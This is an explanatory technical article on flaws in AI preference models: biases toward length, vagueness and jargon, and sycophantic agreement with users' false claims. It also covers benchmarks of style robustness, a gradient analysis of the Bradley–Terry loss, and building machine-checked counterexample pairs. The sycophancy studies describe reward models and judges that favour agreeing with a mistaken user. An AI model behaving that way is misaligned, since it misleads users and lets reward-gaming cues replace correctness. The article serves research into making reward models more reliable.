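Four preference models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs on average. They favoured the longer version in 60.1% of pairs, while people did in 33.7%. They favoured the version with more jargon in 47.5% of pairs and people did in 20.9%, so the models were roughly indifferent to something that people disliked. They chose the vague version about 61% of the time and disagreed with people on more than half of those pairs. Their strongest preference was for structure, at 89.5%, but this was one of the smallest problems because people liked lists about as much.

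Some of the disagreement must be noise in the human judgements. The published agreement rates imply that the three raters were unanimous on only about 16% of the length pairs and 22% of the sycophancy pairs. The raters of the vagueness pairs were unanimous on about 57%, but those raters were the researchers themselves, who knew what they were looking for. The four models also don't provide independent evidence, since they all learned from the same public preference dataset, Skywork.

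When used as judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet also favoured long and vague responses more than people did. Even though they read both responses together, they chose the sycophantic version roughly 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

### Traces in the training data

Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the cause in 2,500 pairs from the Skywork data. Annotators chose the response with a list 65.5% of the time when the other had none, and the response with jargon 54.4% of the time when the other had none. By the calculation above, a model that could detect nothing else would add 0.64 points for a list and 0.18 for jargon. If the long defence of the prime formula had a list and the counterexample did not, the extra 0.64 points would cut the counterexample's probability of being preferred from 0.40 to 0.26.

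On the counterfactual pairs, the features had an average correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with the models' choices. The models tended to choose responses with more of these features, which people on the whole slightly disliked.

The training data only partly explain this bias. Length, vagueness and sycophancy each correlated with annotators' choices in the training data about as much as with people's choices on the counterfactual pairs, where people usually rejected the longer version. So an imbalance in the labels doesn't obviously explain why the models prefer longer responses. That preference may come from the underlying language models, or from other features that accompany length in the training data. Training otherwise identical models with and without each imbalance would be a better test than correlations.

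### Repair by added pairs

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to fix this by adding training pairs that penalise a feature. They took pairs in which neither response had the feature, left the chosen response unchanged and had GPT-4o add the feature to the rejected one. Between 500 and 1,000 such pairs per feature, with some ordinary pairs mixed in for structure and jargon, were enough to change the models' behaviour. The table gives the changes in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

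| Feature | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |

Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on RewardBench barely changed. But miscalibration rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute the increases to overcorrection. The models had favoured lists about as much as people did, and flattery somewhat less, so reducing their preference for either moved them away from human judgement. This explanation is plausible, but both increases are small enough to be chance, and only the improvements for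 vagueness and jargon are clearly real.

After the repair, the models chose the longer version much less often, but their agreement with people barely improved. They seem to have learned a weaker preference for length without learning which long responses are better.

In the added pairs, the response with the extra feature is always the worse one, so the model learns to penalise the feature. That would be a mistake for counterexamples, where a long response that works through the factorisation of 1681 should beat a short one that wrongly calls 1601 composite. If the feature appeared on the chosen response in half of the pairs and on the rejected response in the other half, its log-odds would be zero and the pairs wouldn't teach the model to reward or penalise it.

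### Agreement with the person who made the claim

Agreement with the user differs from other surface features because presenting a counterexample means contradicting the user's claim. If the user writes "I think this formula always gives primes", a response that defends the formula agrees with the user, and one that presents a counterexample disagrees. Rewarding agreement therefore penalises presenting a counterexample. This favours the right response when the claim is true but the wrong one when it is false.

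In an early study, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of responses from Anthropic's HH-RLHF data on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy. They then used logistic regression on these comparisons to predict which response people had chosen. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, though truthfulness also helped. No single feature changed the probability by more than about six percentage points. Raising the probability from 50% to 56% takes only a 0.24 increase in a response's score, which would reverse a ranking only if the two scores were already close.

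"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" tested the preference model behind Claude 2 by using it to pick the best of several candidate responses. The model picked more truthful responses when its prompt included a user asking for the truth. It was the same model in both cases, so it could detect which responses were more truthful, but it scored some of them lower without that request.

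More recent work suggests that annotators' bias towards agreement is weak and often justified. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used a language model to grade how much responses in three human preference datasets agree with the user. The chosen response was more agreeable than the rejected one in 35.5% of HH-RLHF pairs and less agreeable in 24.9%, a margin of 10.6 points. The margin was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which collects judgements from five countries. The margin was often large where agreement was appropriate. For valid factual claims, for example, it reached 14.5 points in HH-RLHF. For invalid claims about morals and relationships, it ranged from +23.4 points in Chatbot Arena to −2.3 in Community Alignment.

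If most users in the training data are right, the chosen response will usually agree with them for good reason, and a preference model may mistakenly learn that agreement itself is a sign of quality. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise this possibility but could not confirm it because they trained no preference model on the labels.

The instructions given to a judge can introduce the same bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write grading criteria for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. Its criteria for social harmony rewarded responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". A judge following that rule would mark down the working counterexample in a pair. The researchers trained small chatbots on such criteria, and these agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases, compared with 36.9% for chatbots trained on criteria for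 the opposite values. The researchers chose the values to provoke this effect, so accidental cases are probably milder.

### How often agreement outscores correction

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) tested three public preference models on prompts that contained a mistaken belief. In one example, a user asks whether muscle can turn into fat and adds that the answer is probably yes. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 responses that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and the preference models scored them all. The responses that agreed had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts.

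The three preference models usually ranked correction above agreement, but not reliably. Their rates were similar across sizes from 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, though leading developers use much larger models. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that the two groups of responses came from different instructions and may differ in length and tone. Some of the apparent preference for agreement could therefore be a preference for an encouraging style.

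The same study explains mathematically how annotators' choices lead to such scores. For each pair of an agreeing response $y_1$ and a correcting response $y_0$, let $P(y_1 \succ y_0)$ be the probability that an annotator prefers agreement. The bias on a prompt is the average log-odds over all these pairs:

$$B = \mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{P(y_1 \succ y_0)}{1 - P(y_1 \succ y_0)}\right]$$

If the Bradley–Terry model fits the annotators' choices and data are unlimited, agreement gets the higher average score exactly when $B$ is positive. This can happen to be false even when agreement wins most comparisons. For example, if annotators choose agreement 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten and 1% of the time in the tenth, agreement wins 54% of comparisons overall. But averaging the log-odds gives $B$ = (9 × 0.405 − 4.595) / 10 = −0.09, so correction scores higher on average. A few counterexamples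 that nearly every annotator recognises could therefore offset a widespread, mild preference for agreement.

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is worst when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the responses, since that person may share the mistake. They didn't test this, but having someone other than the claim's author label a counterexample pair is an easy precaution.

One proposed correction subtracts a fixed penalty from the score of any response that endorses a false belief. This is nearly circular for counterexamples, because someone must already know that the claim is false to apply the penalty. A penalty on all agreement would avoid this problem but would also lower the scores of correct defences of true claims.

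These findings don't quite match those of *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, in which preference models favored sycophantic responses less than people did. But that paper varied how warmly a response treats the user's opinion, whereas these findings come from varying whether a response accepts a factual error. A counterexample can be warm about the question and still say that the claim is false.

### Subtle errors in a better layout

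RM-Bench, the benchmark by Liu and colleagues that includes the Schrödinger's cat example, tests whether a preference model gives more weight to a subtle error than to style. GPT-4o wrote nearly all of the responses, both right and wrong, so the quality of the writer reveals little about which response is correct. For mathematics and programming, Liu and colleagues sampled several answers to each problem and kept one correct and one incorrect. For factual questions, they had GPT-4o insert errors into correct answers, and people checked the results.

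Each response came in three styles: concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. Pairing every style of the correct response with every style of the incorrect one gives nine comparisons. The styles match in the three "normal" comparisons, the correct response has the more elaborate style in the three "easy" ones, and the incorrect response has it in the three "hard" ones. A short counterexample against a long, well-formatted defence most resembles the hard condition. These are accuracies from October 2024 for four of the models.

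| Model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% |
| BTRM-Qwen2-7B | 90.7% | 69.7% | 34.5% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% |

The Skywork model had the best overall average, yet changes in style alone took its accuracy from 89.0% to below chance. As a rough comparison, its accuracies convert to log-odds of 2.1 on easy comparisons, 1.1 on normal ones and −0.1 on hard ones, so a better layout counted for about as much as being right. On the hard mathematics comparisons it scored 28.4%, so choosing the lower-scored response would have been much more accurate.

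SOLAR has the opposite pattern. It is a chatbot, so Liu and colleagues derived its scores from the probabilities it assigns to each response. It may favour short responses because the total probability of a text falls with every added word. A model with this bias would rank short valid counterexamples correctly because of their length rather than their validity, and would misrank long valid ones.

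Scoring correctness separately from verbosity didn't solve the problem. Nemotron does this, but its correctness ratings for right and wrong answers in mathematics and programming largely overlapped.

Newer models do better on average. RightDiff scores six points higher than the best model in the original test, which scored 70.1%. But the average covers all nine comparisons and can rise because of gains on the easy ones, so it doesn't show how much resistance to style has improved.

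### Rewordings that should change nothing

Readers can see differences in length and layout, but preference models also react to differences that few people would think to check. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) altered the pairs in RewardBench in 28 ways that should leave the correct ranking unchanged. These included paraphrasing the text, adding typos, putting everything in quotation marks, and adding the comment "bad" to every line of both programs in a pair. Accuracy fell for every type of preference model and judge they tested, sometimes to below 50%. The model that scored best on the original benchmark lost its lead under 18 of the 28 alterations.

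One alteration exposed a flaw in the benchmark's mathematics pairs. The correct solution always puts the final answer in a box, and the incorrect one always puts it under an "Answer" heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, one model's accuracy fell from above 95% to 73%, so part of its original score had come from recognising the box. Counterexample pairs would have the same flaw if, for example, every chosen response began with "False". Wu and colleagues designed the alterations by hand and expect an automated search for a model's weaknesses to cause larger drops.

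Their remedy is to train a preference model to give a response and its paraphrase similar scores. With $s$ as the human rating of response $y$, and $\tilde{y}$ as the paraphrase, the loss is

$$\left(R(x, y) - s\right)^2 + \alpha\left(R(x, y) - R(x, \tilde{y})\right)^2$$

The first term fits the rating, and the second penalises any difference between the two scores. The weight $\alpha$ was 10 in the main experiments. The table compares the resulting model with one trained on the ratings alone. Accuracy on the original pairs is before each slash, and accuracy on the altered pairs is after it.

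| Subset of RewardBench | Ratings alone | With equal scores for paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 / 78.3 | 90.5 / 82.6 |
| Chat Hard | 70.6 / 54.1 | 66.4 / 57.7 |
| Safety | 84.6 / 75.3 | 78.9 / 73.1 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 / 65.9 | 84.9 / 69.1 |

The training made accuracy less dependent on wording in all four subsets, even under alterations very unlike paraphrases. Accuracy on the original pairs fell by 1.7 to 5.7 points, and in the safety subset it also fell on the altered pairs. Wu and colleagues suspect that quirks like the box partly inflated the original scores, so the drop on those pairs may not matter much.

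The method is particularly risky for counterexamples. A language model wrote the paraphrases, with no guarantee that they kept the meaning, and a paraphrase that turns "every integer" into "most integers" changes what a counterexample has to show. The second term also rewards a model for ignoring small changes in wording, and few changes are smaller than replacing 40 with 39. Wu and colleagues didn't test whether their model became worse at detecting such changes. The loss of 1.7 points on reasoning suggests little harm for ordinary errors in mathematics and code, but those errors usually affect more of the text than one wrong digit does.

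## Why the training loss learns little from nearly identical responses

The Bradley–Terry loss changes a preference model very little for each pair of responses that differ by one wrong digit, even though training on such pairs should teach the model to notice wrong digits. The size of the change depends on how badly the model ranks the two responses and how far apart its internal representations of them are. A misranked pair of nearly identical responses can therefore change the model less than a dissimilar pair that it already ranks correctly.

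### The gradient of a linear score

Let $h$ be the internal state at a response's final token, a vector of a few thousand numbers. Leaving out a constant that cancels, the last layer computes the score $r = w \cdot h$, where $w$ is a vector of weights. If the chosen response has representation $h_c$ and the rejected one has $h_r$, the gap between their scores is

$$d = w \cdot h_c - w \cdot h_r = w \cdot (h_c - h_r)$$

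The loss is $L = -\log \sigma(d)$. The derivative of $\log \sigma(d)$ with respect to $d$ is $1 - \sigma(d)$, and the derivative of $d$ with respect to $w$ is $h_c - h_r$. The chain rule then gives the gradient and its length, or norm:

$$\nabla_w L = -\left(1 - \sigma(d)\right)(h_c - h_r), \qquad \|\nabla_w L\| = \left(1 - \sigma(d)\right)\,\|h_c - h_r\|$$

The prediction error, $1 - \sigma(d)$, is the probability the model gives to the wrong order. It is close to 1 for a badly misranked pair, 0.5 for a tie, and close to 0 for a pair the model confidently ranks correctly. The representation distance, $\|h_c - h_r\|$, measures how differently the model represents the two responses. If a number in $h$ is the same for both responses, its weight doesn't change.

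| | Misranked, nearly identical | Correctly ranked, dissimilar |
|---|---|---|
| Score gap $d$ | −0.5 | 1 |
| Prediction error | 0.622 | 0.269 |
| Representation distance | 0.1 | 2 |
| Gradient norm | 0.062 | 0.538 |

The pair that needs no correction changes the weights almost nine times as much as the pair that does.

The effect on the ranking is more lopsided still, because the distance enters twice. A training step with learning rate $\eta$ adds $\eta(1 - \sigma(d))(h_c - h_r)$ to $w$, which raises the pair's own score gap by

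$$\eta\left(1 - \sigma(d)\right)\|h_c - h_r\|^2$$

With $\eta = 0.1$ and fixed representations, it takes about 890 steps to bring the nearly identical pair's gap from −0.5 to zero. A pair with the same starting gap and a distance of 2 takes three. Preference models are often trained on each pair only once, so training on a close pair does little to correct its ranking. The correction has to come from many other pairs whose representations differ in the same direction.

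### From the last layer to the whole network

Developers usually train every layer and not only the last one. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When Distance Distracts*, extend the analysis to the other layers, whose parameters are written $\phi$. The matrices $J_c$ and $J_r$ describe how each representation changes when $\phi$ changes, and the gradient for those layers is

$$\nabla_\phi L = -\left(1 - \sigma(d)\right)(J_c - J_r)^{\top} w$$

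If $J_c$ and $J_r$ differ by at most a constant $L_g$ times the representation distance, the gradient for the whole network satisfies

$$\|\nabla L\| \le \left(1 - \sigma(d)\right) k\,\|h_c - h_r\|, \qquad k = \sqrt{1 + (L_g \|w\|)^2}$$

This is only an upper bound, whereas the result for the last layer is exact. The bound's assumption is plausible for two texts that match almost everywhere, since the network does nearly the same computation on both. It is less safe for very different texts that happen to have similar representations.

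Xie and colleagues therefore computed how strongly the score gap responds to changes in all the parameters and compared this with the representation distance. Across pairs, the correlation was 0.93 for Gemma 2B, a small language model from Google. For Meta's Llama 3.2 3B, it was 0.68 at the start of training and 0.93 later. Among pairs with nearly equal prediction errors, the gradient norm still rose with distance. Of the four RewardBench categories, reasoning pairs had the smallest average distance and the smallest average gradient.

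### Dividing by the distance

The correction that Xie and colleagues propose, NormBT, divides each pair's loss by its representation distance:

$$L_{\text{NormBT}} = -\frac{\mu}{\|h_c - h_r\| + \epsilon}\,\log \sigma(d)$$

Here $\mu$ is a running average of the distance over recent pairs, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The gradient calculation treats the fraction as a constant, so the model can't reduce the loss just by increasing the distance. With $\mu = 1$, the two pairs in the table get weights of 10 and 0.5, and their gradient norms become 0.62 and 0.27, so the misranked pair now has the larger effect on the model's parameters.

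The change to the score gap has two distance factors, and NormBT removes only one of them. The nearly identical pair would still need about 90 steps to reach a tie, down from 890. These counts are for the last layer alone, and training the rest of the network could also move the representations apart.

Xie and colleagues trained Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 3B on 80,000 pairs from each of two public datasets. The table shows how much NormBT changed accuracy on RewardBench, in percentage points, compared with the ordinary loss.

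| Model and training data | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, Unified-Feedback | +0.6 | −0.6 | 0.0 | +5.3 |
| Llama, Unified-Feedback | +1.4 | −0.1 | +2.5 | +5.2 |
| Gemma, Skywork | +2.5 | +0.1 | +0.1 | +3.3 |
| Llama, Skywork | −2.2 | +0.4 | −1.1 | +7.6 |

Accuracy improved consistently only in reasoning, the category with the closest pairs. Accuracy on Chat Hard barely changed, even though the models trained on Unified-Feedback ranked at most half of that category's pairs correctly. NormBT evidently helps with close pairs and not with difficult pairs in general. A repeat with five random seeds and half the data raised reasoning accuracy by 5.2 points, with a standard error of 2.1, so the gain is probably real but its size is uncertain.

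In one pair that only the NormBT model ranked correctly, two programs for finding the largest prime factor of a composite number $n$ differ by one letter. Both go through the divisors $j$ of $n$, but the correct program tests whether $j$ is prime, while the faulty one tests whether $n$ is prime. Because $n$ is composite, the faulty program returns 1 for every valid input.

Part of the gain in reasoning may have come from the preference model learning to use a formatting cue better, because the category includes the mathematics pairs in which the format of the final answer reveals the label. The gains on RM-Bench were also much smaller. Overall accuracy rose from 57.9% to 59.0% and mathematics from 54.0% to 55.8%, while programming stayed at about 50%. RM-Bench takes its right and wrong programs from separate attempts at a problem, so they probably differ by more than one letter, which leaves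 NormBT less to correct. Xie and colleagues didn't report the distances that would confirm this.

The running average is also important. Without it, Gemma's reasoning accuracy fell to 65.0%, well below the 75.4% it reached with the ordinary loss. Removing the average changes the overall size of the training steps, so an unsuitable learning rate may account for some of the drop.

Changing the influence of individual pairs can also change the score gaps without changing the rankings much. In *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals*, Lin, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained preference models with five losses, including NormBT. They replaced each label with a target probability slightly below 1, then shuffled these targets among the pairs. Relative to its size with standard labels, the average score gap fell from 90% before shuffling to 82% after under the ordinary loss, and from 92% to 86% under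 NormBT. Ranking accuracy stayed within one percentage point of the models with standard labels. However, the targets all lay between 0.905 and 0.995, so this was a milder change than multiplying one pair's loss by ten.

### Where counterexample pairs would fall

No published study has measured representation distances for counterexample pairs, so what follows is an inference. The responses with $n = 40$ and $n = 39$ are nearly as alike as the two programs that differ by one letter, so they probably have similar representations and produce small gradients. The same is probably true of two responses that differ only in whether a case meets one condition of the claim.

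A larger gradient would not necessarily train the network to reward correctness. If the network has not computed by the final token that 1601 is prime, the two representations may differ only because one text contains "39" and the other "40". Training would then raise the scores of responses that contain "40", and NormBT would raise them faster.

A working counterexample and a defence of the false claim reach opposite verdicts, so their representations are probably much further apart. This matters when a training set contains both kinds of pair. Suppose a representation consists of two numbers, one for the verdict "false" and one for whether the argument is sound. Subtracting the rejected response from the chosen one gives (2, 0.1) when the rejected response is a defence, and (0, 0.1) when it is a spurious counterexample. If all weights start at zero, every pair has a prediction error of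 0.5. The total update from 50 pairs of each kind is

$$50 \times 0.5 \times (2,\ 0.1) + 50 \times 0.5 \times (0,\ 0.1) = (50,\ 5)$$

The weight for the verdict grows ten times as fast as the weight for soundness, so the model learns to give disagreement higher scores. It then ranks a spurious counterexample above a correct defence of a true claim.

NormBT would change the total to about (25, 26), a clear improvement, but the model would still misrank the correct defence and the spurious counterexample, which differ by (−2, 0.1). Adding 50 such pairs to the training set under the ordinary loss gives a total of (0, 7.5), leaving only the weight for soundness. In this simplified example, the choice of pairs matters more than the correction to the loss.

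### Similar or dissimilar pairs

Pairs of nearly identical responses isolate the detail that decides which is better, but a preference model learns slowly from them. It learns faster from dissimilar responses, but what it learns also depends on their other differences, including the surface features that already lead preference models to misrank responses.

Labels can also become noisy and expensive when the responses are too much alike, as *From Approximation to Emergence* notes. Xie and colleagues distinguish near-duplicates with no real difference in quality from pairs with a small but decisive difference. The ordinary loss gives both kinds of pair a small gradient, which is desirable for the near-duplicates. NormBT strengthens the gradient for both, so a wrong label on a pair with a tenth of the average distance would count ten times as much as under the ordinary loss. This is a minor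 concern if a program has checked the counterexample, but a serious one if the label comes from a split vote about what the word *game* covers.

The most direct evidence on which pairs to choose comes from chatbots. Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a chatbot on preference pairs without a separate preference model. They propose a measure of how much of the difference between two responses is useful:

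$$\text{DCRM} = \frac{\sigma(r_\Delta) - 0.5}{e_\Delta + p_\Delta + 1}$$

The numerator contains $r_\Delta$, the amount by which an existing preference model scores the chosen response higher. The denominator contains $e_\Delta$, the number of token edits needed to turn one response into the other, and $p_\Delta$, the difference between the log probabilities that the untrained chatbot assigns to them. A high value means a large gain in quality for a small change in text.

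Across the trained chatbots, the average DCRM of the training data correlated at 0.59 with improvement on AlpacaEval, a benchmark that compares a chatbot's answers with GPT-4's. The correlation was 0.43 for the quality gap alone and −0.51 for the edit distance alone. On another benchmark, MT-Bench, DCRM's correlation with improvement was only 0.20.

Experiments that selected pairs from a fixed pool are more informative than these correlations. In one, Huang and Goyal sampled several responses per prompt from Llama 2 7B and trained the model on selected pairs. Training on pairs with high DCRM raised its AlpacaEval win rate from 12.6% to 22.4%, while training on the closest pairs regardless of quality raised it to only 14.8%. When the responses came from two other models, considering closeness as well as the quality gap did help. Selecting by DCRM instead of by the gap alone raised the win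 rate from 16.2% to 16.8% for Llama 2 and from 21.7% to 24.5% for the smaller Llama 3.2 1B.

Llama 2 also learned the wrong features from dissimilar pairs. When the chosen response always came from a stronger model and the rejected one from a weaker model, it learned to write more emojis and bold text. In a mathematics experiment, the chosen solutions came from people and the rejected ones from Llama 2 itself. Training on these pairs reduced the model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, from 23.9% to 18.2%. It had learned to write more digits, often in nonsensical calculations.

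These results don't carry over directly to preference models. DPO changes the probability of every token in a response, while a preference model learns from one score per response. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) also shows that DPO training can make the chosen response less likely, and that the effect is more severe when the internal representations of the two responses are closely aligned. Preference models don't have this problem because they don't generate responses.

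In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) added two kinds of pairs to the training data for preference models. For the first, they had Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrite answers to improve or worsen one aspect, such as factual accuracy, while keeping the rest as similar as possible. For the second, they placed pairs of answers under unrelated questions and labelled them as ties, since neither answer was useful there. With both kinds added, the reasoning accuracy of their three scoring models on RewardBench rose by between 4 and 9 points, and their Chat Hard accuracy by between 7 and 15.

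Models trained on the rewrites without ties did worse than every version trained with ties. The gains don't show what closeness alone contributes, because Srivastava and colleagues kept only the added pairs that an earlier preference model had misranked or been unsure about. A rewritten answer may also differ from the original by whole sentences rather than one digit.

The gradient suggests why ties help. For a tied pair, the loss is lowest when the scores are equal, and its gradient for the last layer is

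$$\left(\sigma(d) - 0.5\right)(h_1 - h_2)$$

Representation distance is useful when two responses look very different but deserve the same score, because it produces a strong correction if the model scores them differently. For the prime-number claim, one such pair could be a one-line refutation with $n = 40$ and a long, formatted one with $n = 41$, which gives 1763 = 41 × 43. Training on a tie between them would teach the model to ignore length and layout, while nearly identical pairs with $n = 40$ and $n = 39$ would teach it the arithmetic more slowly.

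## Building pairs where a counterexample can be checked by machine

A preference model needs many nearly identical pairs to learn what separates a working counterexample from a spurious one. In mathematics and programming, developers can make these pairs in bulk and have a program label them. The construction has five steps:

1. Obtain a false claim.
2. Find a case that refutes it.
3. Write a second response around a similar case that does not refute it.
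4. Check both cases by machine.
5. Label the working case as chosen and the spurious one as rejected, and discard the pair if either check is inconclusive.

No published dataset appears to follow all five steps. Three projects have produced most of the necessary material, but they test or train models that write counterexamples rather than rank them. The ranked pairs described here are therefore examples of what could be built from that material.

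### False claims from proved theorems

It is easy to invent a false claim, but most invented ones are too easy to refute. A theorem that has lost one of its conditions is a better source. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Disprove*, start from theorems with proofs in Lean, a language in which software can check every step of a proof. They delete one condition and keep the conclusion. If the theorem has conditions $H_1, \dots, H_k$ and conclusion $P$, deleting $H_k$ leaves a claim whose counterexamples satisfy

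$$H_1(x) \wedge \dots \wedge H_{k-1}(x) \wedge \neg P(x)$$

Any such $x$ must violate $H_k$, because otherwise $P$ would be true by the theorem. Every counterexample to the weakened claim is therefore a spurious counterexample to the original theorem. It fails exactly one condition, as the crocodile does with the claim about mammals.

Deleting a condition doesn't always make a theorem false, since some conditions are redundant. The 575,000 problems that Li and colleagues generated by deleting conditions are therefore only candidates, and a developer needs a counterexample for each one before treating its claim as false.

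### One theorem worked through

One of their examples comes from a competition problem about a sequence of integers $x(0), x(1), x(2), \dots$ From $x(5)$ onwards, every term follows the rule

$$x(n) = x(n-1) - x(n-2) + x(n-3) - x(n-4)$$

Three of the terms are given: $x(10) = -267$, $x(11) = 211$ and $x(12) = 375$. The theorem is that if $x(13)$ is not 420, then $x(14)$ is not 523. The proof is one application of the rule:

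$$x(14) = x(13) - 375 + 211 + 267 = x(13) + 103$$

Deleting the condition $x(13) \ne 420$ leaves the claim that $x(14)$ is never 523. This is false, because $x(13) = 420$ gives $x(14) = 523$.

A counterexample has to be a whole sequence, so the remaining terms must also follow the rule. Li and colleagues give one that repeats every ten terms: −267, 211, 375, 420, 523, then the same five numbers with their signs reversed. Because the sequence repeats, ten calculations are enough to check the rule for every $n$.

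Raising 375 and 420 by one each produces a near-miss. The new sequence also follows the rule throughout, and $x(14) = 421 - 376 + 211 + 267$ is still 523, but its $x(12)$ is 376 and the claim requires 375. The other kind of spurious counterexample meets all the conditions but agrees with the claim. Setting $x(13) = -103$ produces one, since $x(14)$ is then 0.

| Sequence from $x(10)$ to $x(14)$ | Conditions | Is $x(14)$ 523? | Result |
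|---|---|---|---|
| −267, 211, 375, 420, 523 | All hold | Yes | Refutes the claim |
| −267, 211, 376, 421, 523 | $x(12) = 375$ fails | Yes | Spurious |
| −267, 211, 375, −103, 0 | All hold | No | Spurious |

The chosen response uses the first sequence, and a rejected response uses either of the other two. When the rejected response uses the near-miss, the two responses can differ in only a few digits, and every sum in the rejected one is correct.

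### Checking the case that the response gives

The machine has to prove that the sequence in the chosen response meets every condition and breaks the conclusion. The rejected response needs its own proof that a condition is violated or that the conclusion holds, because proof software can fail on a true statement when it runs out of time. Li and colleagues allowed each proof only 60 seconds and 8 gigabytes of memory. Here the proof for the rejected response is trivial, because 376 is not 375 and 0 is not 523.

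The machine also has to check the specific counterexample in the response, not just prove that one exists. In *Learning to Disprove*, one language model, Qwen3 8B, proposes a counterexample in words, and a second, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 7B, writes a Lean proof that a counterexample exists. The proof is supposed to use the proposed counterexample but often uses a different one. Li and colleagues list this as a source of inaccurate rewards. In a set of training pairs, the same fault would label some invalid counterexamples "chosen".

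In one recorded attempt at an earlier, misstated version of the sequence problem, Qwen3 started from the wrong equation and proposed a sequence with imaginary terms, although the problem requires integers. A suitable integer sequence does exist, so a proof of existence would pass even though the sequence Qwen3 proposed is invalid.

The remedy is to write the proposed case into the formal statement. For the claim that $n^2 + n + 41$ is always prime, the check of $n = 40$ is one line of Lean:

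```lean
example : ¬ Nat.Prime (40^2 + 40 + 41) := by norm_num
```

The command `norm_num` does the arithmetic, and Lean accepts the proof. If 39 replaces 40, Lean rejects the proof and instead accepts one that the resulting number is prime, as the label "rejected" requires. The condition $n \ge 0$ needs no separate line because `Nat` covers only the natural numbers, which in Lean include zero.

### How many claims get a verified counterexample

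Li and colleagues trained both models by having them attempt problems and learn from the successes. Most early attempts fail and give the models nothing to learn from, so the researchers added a second, easier target. For the sequence problem, this target is to prove that some sequence has $x(13) = 420$, meaning that the deleted condition can fail. With a weight of 0.8 on the main target, the trained system solved about 49% of 3,000 held-out problems at the first attempt and 54% within nine attempts. Training on the main target alone gave 43% and 47%.

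The easier target would make a poor label for ranking, because a sequence in which every term is 420 satisfies it but breaks the rule and has the wrong values for the three fixed terms.

Most of the improvement came from training the model that writes proofs. With both models untrained, the system solved 26.2% of the held-out problems at the first attempt. Training only the model that proposes counterexamples raised this to 30.9%, while training only the proof writer raised it to 47.2%. Much of what the system learned was evidently how to write proofs in Lean, which is a different skill from recognising a good counterexample.

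If the 54% rate held for all 575,000 candidates, the method would produce verified counterexamples to roughly 310,000 claims. Many would be similar. The models stopped improving after about half of the training data, which Li and colleagues take as a sign that a substantial part of it is redundant.

The unsolved candidates are less useful because some are true and others are false claims that the system failed to refute. A developer could add one as a true claim only after finding a proof.

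### Programs as claims

Lean is unnecessary when the claim is that a program works, because a developer can run the program. The REFUTE benchmark consists of incorrect programs from Codeforces, a site for programming contests, and a model has to find an input on which each one fails. Sinha and colleagues began with 647 problems from contests held between January 2024 and January 2025. They removed

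- 152 problems that need an interactive grader or allow several correct outputs
- 92 easy problems, where the errors are more likely to be trivial
- 58 problems whose incorrect program failed within a minute on random inputs, generated without looking at the program
- 21 problems whose program contained a planted error, triggered only by one unlikely number

Filtering left 324 problems, each with one incorrect program, an official correct solution and a script that checks whether an input is allowed. Where possible, the incorrect program was one that had passed all of the organisers' tests before another contestant found an input that made it fail.

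To check a counterexample, the script first tests whether the input meets the problem's constraints. The incorrect program and the official solution then both run on it, and different outputs mean that the counterexample works. Problems with several correct outputs had to be excluded because two programs could give different answers and both be right, so the checker would approve spurious counterexamples.

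The best model in the original test, OpenAI's o3-mini, found a counterexample for 8.6% of the programs when prompted without examples. Showing it the correct solution raised this only to 9.3%, although it could solve about 49% of the problems itself, judging by its contest rating. The models all date from early 2025 or before, so the figures are weak evidence of what current models can do. They also measure how often a model finds a counterexample, and recognising one may be much easier.

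Failed counterexamples are useful for building pairs. In one experiment, models wrote their own slow but simple solution, then generated random inputs and searched for one where its output differed from that of a contestant's program. On average, 35% of attempts ended in a spurious counterexample. In 14% of these, the input failed the validity check. In the other 86%, the model's solution was wrong and the contestant's program had handled the input correctly. A developer could use both kinds as rejected responses, with labels taken directly from the checker.

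Chosen responses were scarcer because Codeforces doesn't publish the inputs that broke the harder cases, so someone has to find them again. Sinha and colleagues let three models use the official solution in the search. The best, DeepSeek-V3, found working inputs for 15.1% of the programs, or about 49. Newer models would presumably find more.

The answer format would also need to change, because REFUTE lets a model answer with a program that prints the failing input. This is convenient for a checker, but a preference model that scores the answer in one pass would have to work out what the program prints before it could judge the input. Pairs built from short inputs, with the expected and actual outputs written out, would be a fairer test of whether the model can recognise a counterexample.

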